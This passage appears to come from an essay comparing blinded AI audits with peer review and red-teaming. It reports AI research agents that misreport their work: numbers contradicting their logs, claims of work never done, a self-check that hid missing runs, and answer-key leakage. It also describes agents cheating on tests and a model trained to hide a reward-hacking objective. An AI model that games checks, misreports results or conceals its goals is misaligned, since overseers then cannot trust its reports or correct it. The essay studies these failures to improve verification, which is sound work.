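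*How good are slop-vestigators?*, named after Greenblatt's joking term for the investigation, measures how much AI investigators miss. Its benchmark gives models the logs of a different incident, in which OpenAI agents used a public wiki as a message board. It then compares the models' reports with 38 findings from a human investigation. The score depends mostly on how many of those findings a report covers, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%. More time usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. The benchmark does not measure false alarms directly. Its main measure does not penalise invented findings, though they take up space in a report of at most 3,000 words.

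### Settling a flag

Adjudication can begin with a runnable demonstration. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a study of how smaller or older models can review the work of a stronger coding agent, distinguishes three kinds of evidence:

- **Testimony** is the agent's own account, including any test output that it quotes.
- **Structured evidence** is material that the review system has selected and organised but not checked.
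- **Grounded evidence** comes from a check that the review system ran itself.

An auditor's statement that it recalculated a rate and got 81% is testimony, but it becomes grounded evidence once someone else runs the auditor's short script on the frozen data and gets the same result. The script can still calculate the wrong thing, so whoever runs it should also check that it tests the claim in question.

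A good demonstration can make a flag very quick to check. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, explains that if an AI shows that a lemma fails for n = 2, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real, but with so few flags, the true precision could be as low as about 55%.

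Some claims do not allow such a test. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* argues that different kinds of claims must be adjudicated differently. For numerical experiments, it lists rerunning them, stress-testing them and comparing the paper with the code, but also judging whether the design is adequate and how much the finding matters. A script can do the reruns but cannot judge the design. The astrophysics list contains both kinds of flag. The fourth item alleges that a method for simulating supernovae does not conserve momentum exactly, although its paper claims that it does. In principle, someone could test that by adding up the momentum before and after a simulated explosion, but no such calculation would settle whether the galaxy simulations "match" the observations.

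A second auditor should then try to refute the remaining flags. It should preferably run on another company's model and examine the data before reading the first auditor's reasoning. If the two disagree, the record should include both verdicts. The system in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) saves a checker's judgement and a verifier's judgement separately, and the verifier must give a reason for any correction. The system also keeps the command and raw output of every attempt to run the code. The agent works on a copy of the code and records every change, so that readers can check whether a crash came from the original code or from the agent's repairs.

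Next, a person who knows the subject checks the evidence. They should decide separately whether the flag is correct and whether it matters, and should be able to answer "uncertain". People can become careless when nearly every flag they see is right, so the organisers could mix in a few flags they know to be false and see whether the checker rejects them.

The authors should then receive the flags and the evidence and have a chance to respond before publication, as Gao and Xiao recommend. They have an interest in the outcome, so their reply should count as evidence but not as a veto. The conference system links each finding to the authors' reply and any revised code, so readers can see whether the authors disputed the problem or fixed it.

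The last step is to publish the results, including the rejected flags. Castillo-Ramirez proposes a public record for each paper that lists the mistakes people have reported and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. If the record also gave the reasons for rejecting flags, anyone could calculate the auditor's precision, and later auditors would be less likely to raise the same false alarms. But a rejected flag may still harm an author's reputation, so the verdict must be as prominent as the flag. The record would also reveal a study's conclusions, so a later blinded auditor should not see it until it has filed its own results.

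### What the checking costs

If checking a flag takes t minutes on average, then each confirmed error costs

human time per confirmed error = t / precision

Suppose a person takes 20 minutes to check each flag. People would confirm 19 errors by checking the 46 flags from the auditor with 40% precision, which would take about 15 hours, or about 50 minutes per confirmed error. They would confirm 12 errors by checking the 166 flags from the auditor with 7% precision, which would take about 55 hours, or more than four and a half hours per confirmed error.

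At the same 20 minutes each, checking all of AuditOwl's findings would take about 200 hours, or a little over two hours for a typical paper. That seems reasonable for a paper that other researchers will build on. The astrophysics flags require more expertise to judge, and at an hour each, all 872 would take one specialist about 22 working weeks. In the OpenAI investigation, just reading a thousand pages of analysis at three minutes a page would have taken 50 hours, so the investigators had to accept much of it without checking.

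Running the auditor can be very cheap, as with RepoAudit, which cost an average of $2.54 per project. When flags cost much less to produce than to check, whoever runs the auditor has little reason to hold back doubtful ones unless they also have to pay for the checking.

People can save time by checking the most serious flags first. Checking only the findings that AuditOwl rated high or medium would have reduced the number to check by 36%. But this relies on the auditor's own ratings, which people shouldn't trust blindly, since Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that verifiers' confidence scores are unreliable. Checking a random sample of the lower-rated flags would show whether the auditor had underrated anything important.

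The audit's operator should do this checking before asking the authors to respond. In the example with 40% precision, 15 hours of checking would spare authors from answering 28 false accusations.

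## Comparison with human peer review and red-teaming

The hours people spend checking an auditor's flags could instead go to peer review or red-teaming. In peer review, other researchers in the field read a paper and advise an editor on whether to publish it. In red-teaming, people or AI agents attack a working system, such as a model or a safeguard, to find out what makes it fail.

| | Peer review | Red-teaming | Blinded AI audit |
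|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker sees | The paper, sometimes with code and data | The working system, sometimes with its internals and training data | The raw data and the plan, without the conclusions |
| Main question | Is the work sound, new and important? | Can anyone make this system fail? | Do the data give the reported result? |
| Errors it can find | Weak designs, overclaims, misread statistics | Failures that earlier tests never triggered | Wrong labels, exclusions, counts and statistics |
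| Cost | Hours of expert time per paper | Hours to weeks of skilled work per system | Often a few dollars of computing per run, plus hours of checking flags |
| Independence | Reviewers took no part in the study, but they read the authors' account first | Testers often rely on the developer for access | The auditor reaches its own answer, but from the authors' files |
| Typical failure | Passing a paper that does not match its code | Finding nothing, without knowing whether there was anything to find | Reporting a defensible choice as an error |

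Most direct comparisons of people and AI at this work used AI agents that could read the paper. These comparisons are good evidence about which faults each tends to notice, but they do not test blinding.

### Two sets of reviews for 72 projects

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda et al., 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. In each project, students fitted a model of a partly hidden process, such as an epidemic, to time-series data. About five fellow students reviewed each project with access to its code, and the instructor evaluated their points and combined them into one review.

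Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the same projects. They could run the code but had no internet access, and each could list at most 15 points. Three of them had a checklist for this kind of analysis, and the fourth had no special instructions.

On average, each agent raised about a third of the points in the human reviews, and the four together raised roughly half. The agent without a checklist also reported about six major problems per project that the human reviews did not mention. Many were bugs that let the code run normally but return a wrong number. One disease model calculated how many people lost their immunity using the number infected instead of the number recovered. Other projects mistakenly loaded their data in reverse order or calculated a benchmark from simulated data.

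One project was meant to compare a model with immigration to one without it. Its code never rebuilt the model after adding immigration, so both versions almost certainly ran without it. Only the agent without a checklist noticed this, and a person who later inspected the code agreed.

Lee, Szegda and colleagues confirmed several such findings by hand but did not check them all, so nobody knows how many were real. One agent could write new rules for itself as it moved between projects, and one of those rules probably led it to object later to a comparison between models for a mistaken reason. An auditor that works through several studies should start each one afresh.

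The human reviewers raised 271 issues that all four agents missed. Of these, 79 were about the argument or narrative, 77 about the interpretation of statistics, 60 about presentation, 40 about how to improve the model, and 15 about the subject or the origin of the data. In one project, the students blamed a flat likelihood curve on the fitting procedure or the shape of the likelihood. A human reviewer pointed out that the data might contain too little information to estimate that parameter.

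Some of these misses reflect the test conditions. One reviewer explained a sudden spike in disease cases by finding a news report that a single facility had submitted about 12,000 of them at once. The agents had no internet access, so they could not have found the report. They may also have noticed some problems and left them out to stay within the 15-point limit. The human reviewers were students, whereas a journal would look for specialists. But journal reviewers often don't read the code, so they would probably miss at least as many bugs.

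More than half of the 271 issues concerned what the results meant or whether the argument was coherent. During its first stage, a blinded auditor cannot see the authors' interpretation, so it could not find most of these issues even if it were a better reader than the agents in this study.

### The AI replication games

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised comparison of human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams at checking research. At seven one-day events between February and November 2024, 288 researchers worked in 103 teams. Each team received a published social-science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to recompute a few chosen results, look for coding errors and propose further tests.

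Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. The "AI-led" teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves. The main models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Recomputed the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to do so | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
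| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The organisers had already recomputed the chosen results with only small changes to the code, so the teams were responsible for their failures to reproduce them. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that teams using AI reported more false errors, and the AI-led teams mostly failed by missing real ones.

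More surprisingly, researchers with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as researchers without it. They may have trusted it too much, but the experiment cannot establish that. The human-only teams that used Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than all the other groups, so the result may depend on the software or the particular papers. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

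The 37% is now out of date. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Claude Opus 4.6 fully recomputed all of the papers that used Python, 75% of those that used R and 71% of those that used Stata. It repaired the original code without help whenever that code would not run on a new machine. GPT-5.3-Codex fully recomputed only 25%, 42% and 29% of the same papers, respectively, and produced no answer for about a quarter of the papers.

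These figures are not strictly comparable with the 2024 ones. The studies used different papers, and the later agents worked directly on the files, while people in the 2024 AI-led teams had to pass everything through a chat window. The later study also measured recomputation, which does not require an agent to notice that the original code is wrong. AI has also become much better at finding planted errors on the CRED benchmark, but only a new round of the games could establish whether human teams still find more of the major errors in real code.

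Cost is a reason to repeat them. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to recompute one study from a leading economics journal, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks.

### Papers that do not match their own records

A peer reviewer who has only the manuscript must trust that the authors did what they describe. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI research agents deserve that trust. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents attempted each follow-up and submitted a paper, the code and the logs. GPT-6 Astra graded every submission against a detailed list of questions, such as whether each reported number matched a log.

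Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The paper did not match the code in 90, the reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many had more than one of these faults.

A manuscript can be internally consistent even when the experiment departed from its plan. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. An auditor that compared the logs with the plan would have found the missing runs.

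Even a visible contradiction may not help, because the AI reviewers that Nguyen and Bagci tested barely lowered their scores for wrong numbers that the reviewers themselves had quoted.

The figure of 114 failed submissions depends on a strict standard, under which a submission failed if it failed any integrity question. If submissions had needed to pass only 90% of the questions, 31 would have passed instead of 21. The figure also depends on the judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was one of the nine contestants. Its own submissions did best, with 11 of 15 passing.

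In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues had another company's model regrade 30 of the submissions. It ranked the groups of agents from different companies in the same order but passed twice as many submissions. The ranking may therefore be sound, but the overall failure rate is uncertain.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had people check 256 numbers from 18 submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only searched the files for the printed number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. To catch them, a checker has to work out which run a number should come from, as it does when it recalculates the result from the raw data.

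Their own checker uses no AI. It examines the words around a number to identify the right source. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. Most of the numbers it could not certify were also correct, which is another reason for auditors to have a "could not check" verdict.

AI agents wrote all these papers. Mismatches may be rarer in papers by people, but they still occur. AuditOwl reported a median of seven discrepancies per paper in NeurIPS 2025 papers, all of which had passed peer review.

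Each submission took more than 14 hours to produce and about 28 minutes to grade. But the grading relied on human judgement from the start, because the scientists made 112 edits to the tasks and questions an AI model had drafted. By their standards, only one submission was both honest and complete, and none achieved what its scientist had asked for. An audit can establish that a paper reports its results honestly, but someone who knows the field has to decide whether those results are worth having.

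### AI referees with and without the code

For twelve weeks in 2026, 936 AI agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote studies, shared their code and data, and reviewed one another's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the preprint that reported the results. One laboratory founded a journal with agents as its editors and referees. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or less than four cents each.

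Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An objection therefore multiplied the odds that a draft was faulty by only

(11/16) / (10/16) = 1.1

The corrected versions disclosed the weakness, and the agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Some of the ten repeated objections may still have been valid, because disclosing a weakness does not always remove it. But an editor could not have used the objections to decide which drafts to reject.

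Reading the code worked much better. When the referees ran out of computing credit, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. The editor posted a warning, and another agent then audited its own submission, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

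A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. The scripts for 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%) overturned the paper's main conclusion. The criticisms were useful leads, but the referees' severity ratings only roughly predicted which ones would overturn the conclusion. Testing only the major criticisms would have missed almost a quarter of the decisive ones.

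The agents were worse at interpreting their results. When they audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output, they confirmed every claim they tested. But among 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant difference as proof of no effect. That conclusion does not follow even when every number is right, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

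### The blind auditing game

In Anthropic's 2025 blind auditing game, one team trained a model with a hidden objective and four others tried to discover it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) calls the team that trained the model the red team and the other four blue teams. This can be confusing, because the blue teams did the work usually called red-teaming.

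The hidden objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The red team invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fake documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. The red team also trained the model to hide this objective.

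| Team | Access | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but not the main tool for examining the model's internals | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

All three successful teams found the fake documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the main body of training data they received. Team 3 never used the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves). It questioned the model and searched the training data for names and terms from the model's outputs, so access to the data seems to have mattered most. Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours that came from the hidden objective.

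Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, especially since they differed in size and experience. Team 4 also had one day less for the second part of the game. The fake documents described the flaws outright, so the game was probably easier for teams with the data than a real investigation would be. On the other hand, a real model might not have been trained to keep its objective secret.

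Blinding served a different purpose here than it does in an audit. The blue teams did not know what the flaw was or how the red team had created it, which made the game a fair test of their methods. The red team could then grade their reports against a known answer. A blinded auditor lacks only the authors' conclusions, which may be right or wrong, and usually nobody has a certain answer to grade it against. An auditor may also do its job perfectly and find no errors, but a blue team that found nothing had failed.

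After the game, Marks and colleagues tested eight search techniques without blinding. Simple searches of the training data often found the fake documents, but the researchers were unsure whether a blind investigator would have thought of the right search terms. An auditor that already knows a study's published result has similar hindsight, and may think a method is reliable because it gives the expected answer.

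Red-teaming a model also differs from auditing a dataset. A model will respond to any new question, so a search for failures has no natural end, and finding none does not prove that there are none. A dataset is fixed, so an auditor can check a specific claim against all of it but cannot find out what an agent would have done with a different prompt. Team 4 could ask the model anything, but it could not rule out that the developers had simply trained the model to show each odd behaviour. The training records could often have ruled that out.

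### Three checks on one experiment

All three practices would benefit Vaid's Experiment 3, in which agents cheated far more often when their instructions explained how code is labelled as accepted.

A peer reviewer could see from the description that the two groups differed in teamwork as well as in the instructions. A reviewer who knows how people use such agents might also ask, after reading two pages, whether cheating on a test with a wrong expected answer is a good guide to what agents do in ordinary work. Reanalysing the data cannot answer that question. Peer review is most valuable for judging whether an experiment tests the right thing and whether its answer matters.

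A red team could run the missing combinations, reword the instructions and try other models. It could also write cheats to evade the program that flags likely cheats, which would show what kinds of cheating Vaid's counts might have missed. These tests produce new evidence, which peer review and blinded auditing cannot do. Exposing consistently falsified records may also require new data.

The blinded auditor would relabel the submissions, decide which runs to count under the plan, and calculate the stratified odds ratio without knowing Vaid's figure. A peer reviewer normally accepts such a figure without recalculating it, and a red team gets a different figure from different data. Suppose a red team repeated the experiment and found that 20% of the agents cheated, where Vaid found 44%. Without an audit, nobody could tell whether Vaid had miscounted or the new conditions had changed the agents'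 behaviour. If an auditor had already reproduced the 44% from the transcripts, a miscount would be an unlikely explanation.

### An order for using all three

The three practices work best in an order that finds each kind of fault while it is still cheap to fix:

1. Before the experiment, two or three people from the field review the plan.
2. During a pilot, a red team attacks the measuring tools, for example by giving the model judge disguised cheats and honest work that looks suspicious.
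3. After the experiment, the researchers submit it to a blinded audit and correct the paper once people have adjudicated the differences.
4. Peer reviewers read the corrected paper together with the audit report.
5. A red team tests the most important claims with new experiments.

Reviewing the plan first could save the most work. Before Experiment 3 began, adding the missing groups would have taken a few lines in the protocol, but afterwards it required another experiment. Testing the model judge early also matters, because every later analysis that uses its labels will share its mistakes.

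The audit should come before peer review of the results, partly because reviewers' comments would reveal the conclusions to the auditor. This order also lets reviewers spend their time on interpretation instead of arithmetic. However, they may treat a clean audit as proof that the paper is right, so the audit report should list what the auditor could not check.

New experiments come last because they usually cost the most, and by then the reviews will have shown which claims matter and the audit will have shown which are fragile. The red team should write its own plan and keep complete logs so that others can audit its findings.

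This order is too slow when a company is about to release a model and wants to rely on a study of its safety. The red team should then start immediately, alongside the audit. A group that can do only one check should choose it according to the claim. Red-teaming is most useful for testing a claim that a system never does something dangerous, and an independent calculation is most useful for checking a reported rate that other researchers will build on. For an early, exploratory study, an hour of a colleague's criticism before the first run may be more useful than either.
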